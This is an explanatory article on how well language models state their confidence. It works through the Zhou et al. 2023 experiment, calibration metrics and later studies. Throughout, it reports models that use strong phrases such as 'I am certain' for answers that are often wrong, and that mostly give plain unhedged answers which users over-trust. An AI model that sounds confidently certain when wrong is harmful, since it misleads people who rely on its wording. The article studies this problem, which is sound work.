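# How reliably language models state their confidence in words, and how often their confident answers are wrong

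## Confidence phrases and how their accuracy is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing, which usually gives some hint of how sure the writer is. Their answers can include the same hints. Researchers study whether answers that come with "I'm certain" are right more often than answers that come with "maybe", and how often the "I'm certain" answers are wrong.

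In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) give an example of a confident wrong answer: "I'm confident the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam." The capital is Dodoma. The paper doesn't attribute the sentence to any model, so it is an illustration rather than a data point. For the experiment, the team tested GPT, Claude and LLaMA-2 models between June and November 2023 on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question that covers 57 subjects. The best-known result is that 47% of the confident answers were wrong. That figure describes systems tested in 2023, all of which newer models have since replaced.

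### Kinds of marker

An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that shows how sure a speaker is. The Tanzania answer can come with several of them, or with none:

| Wording | Kind |
|---|---|
| "I'm confident it's Dar es Salaam." | strengthener: expresses certainty |
| "I'm fairly confident it's Dar es Salaam." | mid-strength marker: somewhere between certainty and doubt |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's Dar es Salaam." | weakener: expresses doubt |
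| "It's Dar es Salaam." | plain statement: no marker at all |

All of these answers are equally wrong. They differ in how much warning they give.

The two main terms come from linguistics, where the categories are messier than the table suggests. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, count as weakeners both hedges such as "somewhat" and phrases such as "I think", which lower the speaker's commitment to a claim. Their strengtheners include boosters such as "undoubtedly" and also verbs such as "know" and "realize", which take the truth of what follows for granted. A phrase that names a source, such as "Wikipedia says", can fall on either side. (In that study the researchers wrote the markers into the questions to see how the models' accuracy responded. Its results therefore concern phrases that a model reads, not phrases that it produces.)

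Two of these boundaries matter for every error figure in this field. The first depends on whether researchers count mid-strength markers such as "I'm fairly confident", which Zhou and colleagues call "weakened strengtheners", as confident. Including them makes the group of confident answers larger and probably changes its error rate. The second depends on whether researchers count plain statements such as "It's Dar es Salaam", which express neither certainty nor doubt, as confident. This decision can affect the results more than all the others, because models mostly answer in plain statements when nobody asks about their confidence.

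### Three situations that are easy to confuse

In ordinary chatbot use, a person asks a question without mentioning confidence, so any confidence marker in the model's answer is spontaneous.

In a different set-up, the researcher asks the model to state its confidence in words. One of the 2023 prompts told the model to "provide your certainty level by using a hedge or a booster". The model has to choose a marker, and the test measures whether it chooses well. Of the 49 prompts in that experiment, 40 asked for expressions of certainty or uncertainty, so the 47% figure mainly describes models that were told to express their confidence.

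Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ends each multiple-choice question with a request for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 corresponds to blind guessing. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Lin and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 to write percentages such as "61%" beside its answers, and by Tian and colleagues, who prompted models for both numbers and phrases such as "highly likely".

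A result from one of these situations does not carry over to another. A model could give sensible percentages on request but never express doubt unprompted, or express doubt at the right moments but state 95% confidence in every answer when asked for a number. A claim that a model "knows when it is wrong" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the prompt asked for.

When a model reasons at length before answering, it also matters when it is asked for its confidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that a number stated before the reasoning can only estimate how likely the model is to solve that kind of question, while one stated afterwards can take account of the particular answer and the reasoning behind it. The two numbers may differ for good reason, for instance when a question looked easy but the reasoning went badly.

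### Three error figures from one table

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 50 of the answers confidently, and 10 of those are wrong. Of the other 50, 30 are wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other answers | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The same 10 answers yield three different percentages, depending on what one divides by.

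- **10 of 50, or 20%, of the confident answers are wrong.** This is the error rate among confident answers. A reader who has a confident answer on the screen and wonders whether to believe it needs this figure.
- **10 of 40, or 25%, of the wrong answers are confident.** This figure is for someone who plans to check only the doubtful answers and wants to know what share of the errors will slip through.
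- **10 of 100, or 10%, of all answers are both confident and wrong.** An organisation that wants to know how many confident errors its users will meet needs this one.

These measures can differ widely. For example, a model might make 40 errors in 100 answers, as before, but word only two answers confidently and get one of those wrong. Half of its confident answers would be wrong, but that one answer would account for only 2.5% of its errors and 1% of all its answers. The main practical problem with such a model would be that it rarely gives a confident answer.

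The 47% figure from 2023 is the share of confident answers that were wrong. It doesn't mean the models were confidently wrong about half the time, because it excludes answers that weren't confident. In the same experiment, 17% of the wrong answers contained strengtheners.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. The same has to hold at every other level, so that answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. An error rate alone therefore does not show whether a model is overconfident. An error rate of 20% is acceptable for answers given with 80% confidence but too high for answers stated as certain.

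In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020), Mielke, Szlam and colleagues call a chatbot linguistically calibrated when the confidence or doubt in its wording matches the likelihood that its answer is right. They tested BlenderBot, a chatbot for casual conversation, on trivia questions. Counting plain statements as confident, only 13.7% of its confident answers were right. They then used a second network to predict whether an answer would be right, and a version of the chatbot that adjusted its wording to the prediction. This raised the figure to 38.9%, but the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72 out of 3,793.

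A phrase such as "I'm certain" contains no percentage, so it can't be compared with a model's accuracy until someone assigns it a number. Researchers can ask people how they interpret the phrase, or they can report how often the answers that use it are wrong and let readers judge. An alternative standard, faithful calibration, ignores whether the answer is correct and compares the wording with the model's intrinsic confidence, which researchers usually estimate from how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

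When confidence is expressed as a number, overconfidence is the average stated confidence minus accuracy, if the difference is positive. If the model in the table attaches 90% to each of its 50 confident answers and 60% to each of the other 50, its average stated confidence is 75%. Its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

An average can hide errors because overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. If the model had put 20% on the other answers instead of 60%, its average confidence would have been 55%, 5 points below its accuracy. That looks like mild underconfidence, but the model would have been overconfident on half of the answers and very underconfident on the other half.

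### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues credit to Naeini and colleagues (2015), avoids the cancelling. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin without regard to its sign, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

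$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ the number of all answers. For the model that states 90% and 60%:

- the gaps are |0.80 − 0.90| = 0.10 for the confident answers and |0.40 − 0.60| = 0.20 for the others;
- ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If a researcher puts all 100 answers of the 90%-and-20% model into one bin, its ECE drops from 0.15 to 0.05, because the opposite errors cancel again inside the bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that averaging within bins lowers the measured error, and gives an example in which the measured error is far below the true error. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and warn that this choice affects the result. ECEs from different papers are therefore hard to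 compare unless the papers used the same bins.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. For the same model:

- the confident answers add 40 × (0.9 − 1)² + 10 × (0.9 − 0)² = 8.5, and the others add 20 × (0.6 − 1)² + 30 × (0.6 − 0)² = 14.0;
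- Brier = (8.5 + 14.0) / 100 = 0.225.

Most of the 8.5 comes from the ten confident errors, which add 0.81 each, while a right answer at 90% adds only 0.01. Squaring also makes the Brier score what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 70% and the model states 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it states 100%, the expected score worsens to 0.30.

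The Brier score, however, depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as on calibration. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and states 25% each time has an expected score of 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as their baseline. A perfectly calibrated version of the model in the table, stating 80% for the confident answers and 40% for the others, scores 0.200. This is worse than the blind guesser, who scores well because most of the guesses are wrong and the stated confidence is low. Brier scores are most informative when the models have answered the same questions, and even then it helps to see their accuracy as well.

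*ConfidenceBench* counts an unreadable answer or a refusal as a random guess at 25%. Leaving refusals out would have unfairly favored the models that refuse most often on hard questions.

### Good ranking with bad numbers

Calibration also differs from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of that ability is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a right answer, picked at random, has higher stated confidence than a wrong answer picked at random, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The 100 answers from the table, with four different ways of attaching numbers to them, give these results:

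| Confident answers / others | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 90% / 20% | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% / 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The model in the last row always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence. Its ECE is therefore perfect, but its confidence is useless for telling which answers are more likely to be correct. Finlay and colleagues give this as the reason for reporting ECE together with the Brier score and AUROC.

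The first three rows have the same AUROC because it depends only on which answers get higher confidence, not on the exact percentages. A model can therefore rank its answers well and still be overconfident. In an extreme case, a model states 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one. Its ranking is perfect, so a user who knew this pattern could identify every error. But if 60 out of 100 answers are right, the model's average confidence is 97.4%, more than 37 points above its accuracy, and a user who took the 95% at face value would believe every wrong answer.

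Such a model is fairly easy to correct, because someone with a sample of checked answers can work out how often it is right at each confidence level it states. This method doesn't work for the last model in the table.

Phrases can show the same pattern. In the 2023 experiment, answers with strengtheners were right more often (53% of the time) than answers with weakeners (32%), but 53% is far below what most people would mean by "I'm certain".

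## The 2023 experiment on GPT, Claude and LLaMA-2

The most detailed case against trusting a model's confidence phrases comes from the experiment behind the 47% figure. Zhou and colleagues gave nine models the same questions with many different instructions, then checked which answers contained a strengthener or a weakener and which were right. The models rarely used either kind of marker unless the researchers asked for one. When the models did use markers, most expressed certainty more often than doubt.

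The researchers presented the paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Bangkok in August 2024, but its results come from 2023 chatbots. Later studies found a much lower error rate for at least one newer model, but also found that newer models still express confidence badly in many conditions.

### Questions and instructions

The nine models belonged to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA-2 families. Each model answered 284 MMLU questions under 49 different prompts, which are the instructions that go with a question. The study included 125,244 queries in total (9 × 49 × 284), so each model answered each question once per prompt.

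The researchers set the temperature to 0.3. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next word. At 0, a model practically always picks the most probable word. At 0.3, answers vary somewhat but usually stay close to the most probable one. The experiment compares the wording of each answer with the answer key. It doesn't directly estimate intrinsic confidence, because that would require repeated answers to the same prompt and the researchers took only one.

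The prompts fell into four types. Suppose the question is about the capital of Tanzania, with Dodoma and Dar es Salaam among the four options:

| Type of prompt | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Basic | Answer the question. |
| Step-by-step | Reason step by step, then answer the question. |
| Marker request | "Respond to the question and using epistemic markers, express your confidence and hesitations." |
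| Marker request with reasoning | A request for markers, plus the instruction to reason step by step. |

The wording in quotation marks is the researchers' own, and the other rows are summaries. The 40 prompts that asked for markers, with or without reasoning, account for 102,240 of the 125,244 answers (82%).

Zhou and colleagues used many prompts because a small change in wording can change a model's answer, so a result from a single prompt might be a quirk of that prompt. They wrote some of the prompts themselves, had ChatGPT generate others, and paid 29 crowdworkers a dollar each to paraphrase a few starting sentences. Some prompts differ only in word order, with one asking for "a hedge or a strengthener" and another for "a strengthener or a hedge". This helps if a model tends to pick whichever kind comes first.

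Some of the paraphrases were less clear than others. One asked the model to specify its confidence with "a softener or an intensifier", and another asked it to use "a mitigator or a bolstering term". A person without a background in linguistics might not understand these terms, and a model might not realize that it should write "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure". The requests also didn't specify how sure a model should be before it uses a strengthener, so the models had to infer from ordinary usage that "I'm certain" should go with answers that are very likely to be right.

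The experiment's 125,244 answers come from only 284 questions, or about five per MMLU subject if the researchers spread them evenly. One badly written question could produce up to 441 wrong answers, one for every combination of model and prompt. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how models respond to different instructions than of how often they are wrong in general.

### Finding the phrases

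There were too many answers to read, so the researchers coded some by hand, turned the phrases they found into search patterns, checked the results and improved the patterns. They repeated this until the accuracy passed 90%, and ended up with a list of 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners.

Many weakeners contain a strengthener, as "I'm not completely certain" contains "completely certain", so searching only for words such as "certain" would not have told them apart. The researchers appear to have dealt with this, because the published counts include 1,114 uses of "not completely certain" among the weakeners and only 731 of "completely certain" among the strengtheners. A search that ignored the "not" would have counted "completely certain" at least 1,114 times.

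The experiment put phrases such as "I'm fairly confident" in a separate category, mid-strength markers. This division into certainty, doubt and something in between closely follows a scheme that José Sanders and Wilbert Spooren developed in a 1996 study of Dutch. It makes the main result harder to dismiss, because the 47% error rate covers only answers with full strengtheners such as "I am certain". It excludes plain statements and "fairly confident" answers, which readers would treat with more caution.

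An accuracy above 90% still leaves room for mistakes. For example, the list of weakeners includes "seems unlikely", which the researchers found 1,192 times. In step-by-step reasoning, this phrase may well refer to an option the model is ruling out, as in "Dar es Salaam seems unlikely, so the answer is Dodoma", which expresses little doubt about Dodoma.

### How often the models used markers

With the basic prompt, only 5 or 6% of the answers contained a marker. (The paper gives one figure in its text and the other in a table.) The share was higher when the researchers asked for reasoning, and much higher when they asked for markers:

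| Type of prompt | Answers with a marker | Answers without a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5–6% | 94–95% |
| Step-by-step | 16% | 84% |
| Marker request | 71% | 29% |
| Marker request with reasoning | 57% | 43% |
| Both types of marker request together | 65% | 35% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the models as reluctant to express uncertainty. The description best fits the basic prompt, which is closest to ordinary chatbot use. With that prompt, about 19 out of 20 answers gave no hint of how sure the model was, although many were wrong. Someone who asked about Tanzania would most likely have got "The answer is (A)" whether or not the model had any basis for it. This is harmful because participants in the researchers' user study treated plain statements much like confident ones.

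The 16% for step-by-step prompts is harder to interpret, because a longer answer has more places where a marker can occur, and a marker in the middle of the reasoning may not apply to the conclusion. The increase from 5 or 6% may be due as much to longer answers as to a greater tendency to express doubt.

When the researchers asked for markers, which could express either certainty or doubt, the models supplied them in about two-thirds of the answers. The models were clearly able to produce the phrases, but it's doubtful whether "reluctance" is the right word for why the other third had none, because a model that was merely unwilling to admit doubt could have written "I'm certain" every time.

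A more mundane explanation is that the models sometimes failed to follow the instruction. They may have misinterpreted an odd term such as "softener", or failed to apply the instruction after reasoning. The drop from 71% to 57% when the prompt also asked for reasoning fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The follow-up study *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) showed three newer models ten worked examples, each with a marker, and then a new MMLU question. In English, GPT-4o gave a marker in only 29% of its answers, while the two Llama-3.1 models did so in more than 99%. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the three, so the missing markers were not a sign of a weak model. When the same questions and examples were in French, it gave a marker in 89% of its answers. Whether a model produces a marker on request can evidently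 depend on things that have little to do with how sure it is.

### More certainty than doubt

Overall, 20% of the answers contained strengtheners and 14% contained weakeners. Together, these are much less than the 65% of answers that had a marker when the researchers asked for one. Mid-strength markers, which belong to neither group, probably explain much of the difference. If the two shares refer to all the answers, they would also be lower because some prompts didn't ask for markers.

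Six of the nine models used strengtheners significantly more often than weakeners. Claude-2 was more balanced, while Claude-Instant and LLaMA-2-7B (7 billion parameters) used weakeners more often. The researchers attribute the overall lean towards certainty to RLHF, because models without this training preferred weakeners.

These were the commonest phrases among the chat models:

| Strengthener | Count | Weakener | Count |
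|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" | 4,585 | "I'm not sure" | 2,338 |
| "I am certain" | 3,833 | "I cannot provide a definitive answer" | 1,931 |
| "I know" | 2,661 | "it is possible" | 1,847 |
| "absolutely certain" | 2,215 | "I cannot say for certain" | 1,795 |
| "I'm confident" | 1,390 | "seems unlikely" | 1,192 |
| "certainty level: high" | 1,110 | "not completely certain" | 1,114 |
| "high degree of certainty" | 1,021 | "not entirely certain" | 947 |
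| "high level of confidence" | 938 | "I don't know" | 804 |
| "undoubtedly" | 857 | "not entirely clear" | 762 |
| "very confident" | 828 | "I'm not entirely sure" | 748 |

The strengtheners often express complete certainty. "Absolutely certain", "completely certain" and "completely confident" occur 3,453 times in total. A person taking a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects could rarely use such phrases honestly.

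The list also shows how much the prompts shaped the answers. People rarely say "certainty level: high" in conversation, but it's a natural reply to a prompt that asks for a "certainty level". The researchers' list also includes "confidence level: high" and two full sentences of the same kind, such as "my certainty level for this answer is high". These four phrases occur 2,820 times in total, so the error rate for confident answers includes many answers in which the model was in effect supplying a rating that the prompt had asked for.

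Responses with some weakeners, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", may not include any of the four options. If the researchers counted these responses as wrong, that would lower the accuracy of answers with weakeners and make the difference between confident and doubtful answers look larger than it was.

A model that got 95% of the questions right should sound certain most of the time, so using more strengtheners than weakeners doesn't by itself make a model overconfident. Whether the models' certainty was justified depends on how often their confident answers were right.

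### How often the confident answers were wrong

Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%, against 25% for blind guessing.

Applying these percentages to 1,000 typical answers gives a rough picture of what a user would have seen:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a strengthener | 106 | 94 | 200 |
| Answers with a weakener | 45 | 95 | 140 |

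In the column of wrong answers, the two numbers are almost the same. A wrong answer was about as likely to come with "I'm certain" as with "I'm not sure". This is perhaps the strongest point against the models, since the main use of a confidence phrase is to warn people about wrong answers. (The calculation treats the averages as if they applied to all the answers pooled together, so it's only approximate.)

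Right answers came with a strengthener more than twice as often as with a weakener. The phrases therefore carried some information, and a user choosing between a confident answer and a doubtful one would have done better to pick the confident one. But the advantage was modest. The AUROC for the 340 answers in the table is about 0.60, where 0.5 would mean that the phrases did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

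Most of the mismatch was on the confident side. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Dodoma" is reasonable for an answer with a 32% chance of being right, but "I'm certain it's Dodoma" is too strong for one with a 53% chance. If readers take "I'm certain" to mean at least 90%, the models' accuracy fell short by at least 37 percentage points. The problem with the weakeners was that most of the wrong answers didn't include them.

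This fault makes the 17% figure, the share of wrong answers that contained a strengthener, less reassuring, because most of the other 83% had no weakener. The table shows 94 wrong answers with a strengthener per 1,000 answers. If these are 17% of all wrong answers, about 550 of every 1,000 answers were wrong, and the models were right only about 45% of the time. Of these 550, only about 95 had a weakener, and around two-thirds had a mid-strength marker or no marker.

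The difficulty of the questions and the wording of the prompts probably contributed to the 47%, but a model with low accuracy can still be reliable when it expresses certainty. A model that can correctly answer 45% of the questions could write "I'm certain" for some of those and "I'm not sure" for all the others, and almost none of its confident answers would be wrong. To do this, it has to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, and choose its words accordingly. The models didn't do this well when asked for markers. The experiment can't show whether they lacked the ability to make this distinction or failed to express it in words.

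Mielke and colleagues had found the same mismatch in BlenderBot before 2023. They could also predict which of its answers would be right, which suggests that BlenderBot, at least, had the information needed to word its confidence more accurately but didn't use it.

### The same measurement on newer models

Rathi and colleagues used the same error measure on GPT-4o and two Llama-3.1 models in five languages. Their study avoids some weaknesses of the 2023 experiment. It has 7,494 questions instead of 284, and native or advanced speakers of each language, rather than the researchers, rated the strength of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7. Only phrases rated 6 or 7 counted as strengtheners. For the Llama models, the researchers trained classifiers to imitate these ratings.

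In English, 11% of GPT-4o's answers with strengtheners were wrong, compared with 36% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 38% for the 8-billion-parameter one. All three rates are below 47%, and GPT-4o's is far below it.

Lower error rates don't necessarily mean that the models chose their words better, because a model that knows more makes fewer errors whatever phrases it uses. GPT-4o got 19% of the English questions wrong overall but only 11% of those it answered with a strengthener, so its confident answers were more reliable than its answers in general. The Llama models got 33% and 41% wrong overall, and their confident answers were about as likely to be wrong as any others, which makes "I'm certain" nearly worthless as a sign that an answer is right. The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o, because the 11% comes from the minority of answers in which it used a marker at all.

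The worked examples may partly explain the Llama results. Each prompt contained five examples with expressions of certainty and five with expressions of doubt, in random order. In one example, the comment on a question about diodes is "It might be B", although B is the right answer. A model that imitated these examples closely would have learned to use these expressions regardless of whether it knew the answer.

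Researchers have since tested models from 2025 and 2026. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 and most of the other models tested expressed confidence poorly in words when the prompt contained only the question. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain helped. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, this reduced GPT-5 mini's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.48 to 0.34, which is still high.

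Asking for a number doesn't reliably prevent confident errors either. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six AI labs, 72% of the wrong answers with a numeric confidence put it at 80 or more out of 100. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 17% of wrong answers that contained a strengthener in 2023, because the auditors asked for a number with every answer, whereas the 2023 models often gave no marker.

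## The argument that models report confidence well when asked in the right form

Most prompts in the 2023 experiment asked for "epistemic markers", "hedges" or "boosters" and left the model to decide what to write. Other researchers had already argued that language models contain usable information about which of their answers are right, and that whether they report it to the user depends on how the question is asked. If so, the 47% reflects the prompts more than the models, and asking for a probability, or for a choice from a fixed list of phrases, should produce better results.

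The argument requires evidence that a model has information about how likely its answers are to be correct, and that it can express this information in an answer. The studies that made the case date from 2022 and 2023. Their figures are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones they used, but researchers were still comparing verbal with numerical expressions of confidence in 2026.

### What a model's probabilities contain

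The best-known evidence that models have information about how likely they are to be right comes from Anthropic. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, nearly all without chat training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers showed it a question with options labelled (A), (B) and so on, and read off the probability of each letter. If the model put 80% on (B), they took 80% as its confidence in (B). They mostly didn't ask the models to state how sure they were.

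The probabilities that the largest models assigned to answer letters matched their accuracy well on MMLU and many other multiple-choice tests. The match was worse when the models had to write out the chosen answer instead of its letter, and much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which the models chose too rarely. The probabilities show which option looks best compared with the others, but they don't show whether any option is true.

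To measure confidence in a single answer, the model was given an open question, then shown its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability it assigned to "True" was taken as its confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right far more often than answers in general. On short questions, showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped.

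The researchers also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, counted the right answers, and trained an extra output on the result. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the prediction rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. The predictions were less dependable on unfamiliar tasks. On a story-completion task, the AUROC was only 0.61 and the Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

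Such a predictor may simply learn which questions are hard for every model. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two models trained on different text. One model's average prediction was 46% for questions only it answered correctly and 41% for questions only the other model answered correctly. For the other model, the averages were 48% and 41%. The predictions therefore contained only a little information about the particular model.

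None of these probabilities appears in the answer a user reads. The team tried having a model write a percentage in reply to "With what confidence could you answer this question?", but saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the extra output. Their results support the claim that the information exists, but provide little evidence about whether a model can report it.

### Training a model to write its confidence

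*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model before ChatGPT, to write a confidence level after each answer to an arithmetic question. The confidence level used in training was GPT-3's own accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 44% of a certain type of subtraction right, every answer to a question of that type was labelled "44%", even if the question was easy.

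The roughly 10,000 training examples covered addition, subtraction and similar tasks. The researchers then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". GPT-3 was much better at questions with several right answers (median accuracy 65%) than at the training questions (21%), so a model that only repeated its usual confidence levels from training would have stated far too little confidence on them.

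These are the Brier scores:

| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Number written by the trained model | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer's own words | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

What the model had learned carried over unevenly to new questions. On questions with several right answers, its written numbers were clearly the best, though still too low on average. On multiplication and division, they were worse than both kinds of internal probability and no better than giving every answer the same confidence.

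Lin and colleagues also present evidence that the training drew on information GPT-3 already had. When they put 50 worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model, its calibration came close to that of the trained version. For this test, they took the model's confidence to be a weighted average of its five most probable numbers rather than the one it would have written. A simple statistical model that used only the operation and the size and format of the numbers in each problem did worse than the trained GPT-3, which suggests that GPT-3 was not just giving low confidence to problems with big numbers.

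The title refers to uncertainty "in words", and the researchers report that words and numbers worked about equally well. The words they used were the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", each standing for a range of 20 percentage points. They had also tried a scale from "lowest" to "highest", but random names worked very slightly better. GPT-3 learned the names as a code, which is good evidence that a model can sort its answers into five levels of confidence and label each one. But it is no evidence that the model uses "I'm certain" as English speakers do, because a name such as "matt" has no prior meaning as a level of confidence.

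### Numbers and phrases from the same chat models

The closest test of the argument came a year later. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, used chat models from the same three families as the 2023 experiment (two GPT models, two Claude models and LLaMA-2-70B) and gave them no extra training. The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia; SciQ, a set of science exam questions; and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The researchers compared several ways of getting a confidence level:

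- They had the model answer ten times and took the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. This is an estimate of intrinsic confidence.
- They asked for a guess and the probability that it was right.
- They asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability.
- They asked for a guess and one phrase from a fixed list that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance".

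The researchers took the number for each phrase from a survey in which 123 people on social media said what probability it suggested to them. In a variant, they instead used how often the model's answers with that phrase had been right on a separate set of questions. If 60% of GPT-4's "likely" answers had been right, for instance, "likely" would count as 60%.

For GPT-4, the expected calibration errors were:

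| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Number, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Number, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrase, number from the survey | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Phrase, number from past accuracy | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

(The paper describes its ECE as an average "(squared)" error, so it is safer to compare these values with each other than with those of other studies.)

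GPT-4's stated confidence, whether in words or numbers, was better calibrated than the agreement among its answers. This main result of the paper surprised the researchers because nobody had trained these models specifically to state probabilities. It held less consistently for the other models. On SciQ and TruthfulQA, Claude 1's phrases and the numbers it gave with a single guess were both less well calibrated than the agreement among its answers.

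Tian and colleagues conclude that models express uncertainty at least as well in numbers as in words. Their tables support a narrower claim, that numbers do better only when the model has to give more than one guess. With one guess, phrases had the lower error in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, and numbers in 7. Numbers had lower error than the single-guess phrases in 11 of the 15 combinations when the model gave two guesses, and in 13 when it gave four. The researchers don't report a version that combines phrases with more than one guess, so the advantage may come from the extra guesses rather than from the numbers.

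The kind of question affected the error more than whether the models used words or numbers. Using the survey's meanings, the error of the phrases ranged from 0.05 to 0.18 across the five models on TriviaQA, and from 0.24 to 0.44 on TruthfulQA. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other sets, but they didn't lower their confidence enough.

The last row of the table looks best on the harder sets because "almost certain" there counts as whatever accuracy the model achieved when using it, so the phrase can't be too strong. Someone who reads "almost certain" in an answer doesn't have that correction and will give the phrase its usual meaning, so the better result doesn't help them.

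Even so, the results are some evidence that chat models of 2023 could express doubt sensibly. On trivia, the confidence GPT-4 expressed in phrases came close to its accuracy when the prompt listed the phrases in order of strength. The 2023 experiment supplied no such list, and some of its requests were unclear, so a clearer request might well have produced better phrases. The two studies can't settle this, because they also used different questions and measures, and Tian and colleagues don't report how often the "almost certain" answers were wrong.

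### Numbers that crowd together at the top

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about numerical confidence. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-70B, on tasks that went well beyond recalling facts: arithmetic word problems, questions about dates, counting objects, common sense, business ethics and professional law. When simply asked for an answer and a confidence level, the models gave mostly numbers between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. On grade-school maths problems, their accuracy was far below their stated confidence.

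When a model mostly picks from 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, its percentages look more exact than "I'm fairly confident" but may carry no more information. The researchers suggest that the models imitate people, who also tend to give round numbers when they say how sure they are.

This is compatible with Tian and colleagues' findings because the two papers use different standards. Tian and colleagues claim that stated confidence is usually better calibrated than the agreement among a model's answers, but it can still be poorly calibrated. In their results, GPT-4's single-guess numbers had an error of 0.350 on TruthfulQA. The tasks also differ. Tian and colleagues tested short factual questions and say it is unclear whether their findings extend to reasoning, which makes up most of the other study.

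Xiong and colleagues also tried to bring the numbers down with better prompts and with repeated answers. Two of their methods show how a number can improve without the model having recognized its mistake:

- In one method, the model divides a problem into steps and gives a confidence for each, and the researchers multiply them. Five steps at 95% give 0.95⁵, or 77%. The result is lower than 95% even if the model was wrongly sure of every step.
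- In another, the model answers several times, and the researchers divide the total confidence behind the chosen answer by the total confidence behind all the answers. If a model says "Dodoma" twice at 90% and "Dar es Salaam" once at 80%, the confidence in Dodoma is 1.8 / 2.6, or 69%. Here the reduction comes from disagreement among the answers, which can indeed be a sign of error.

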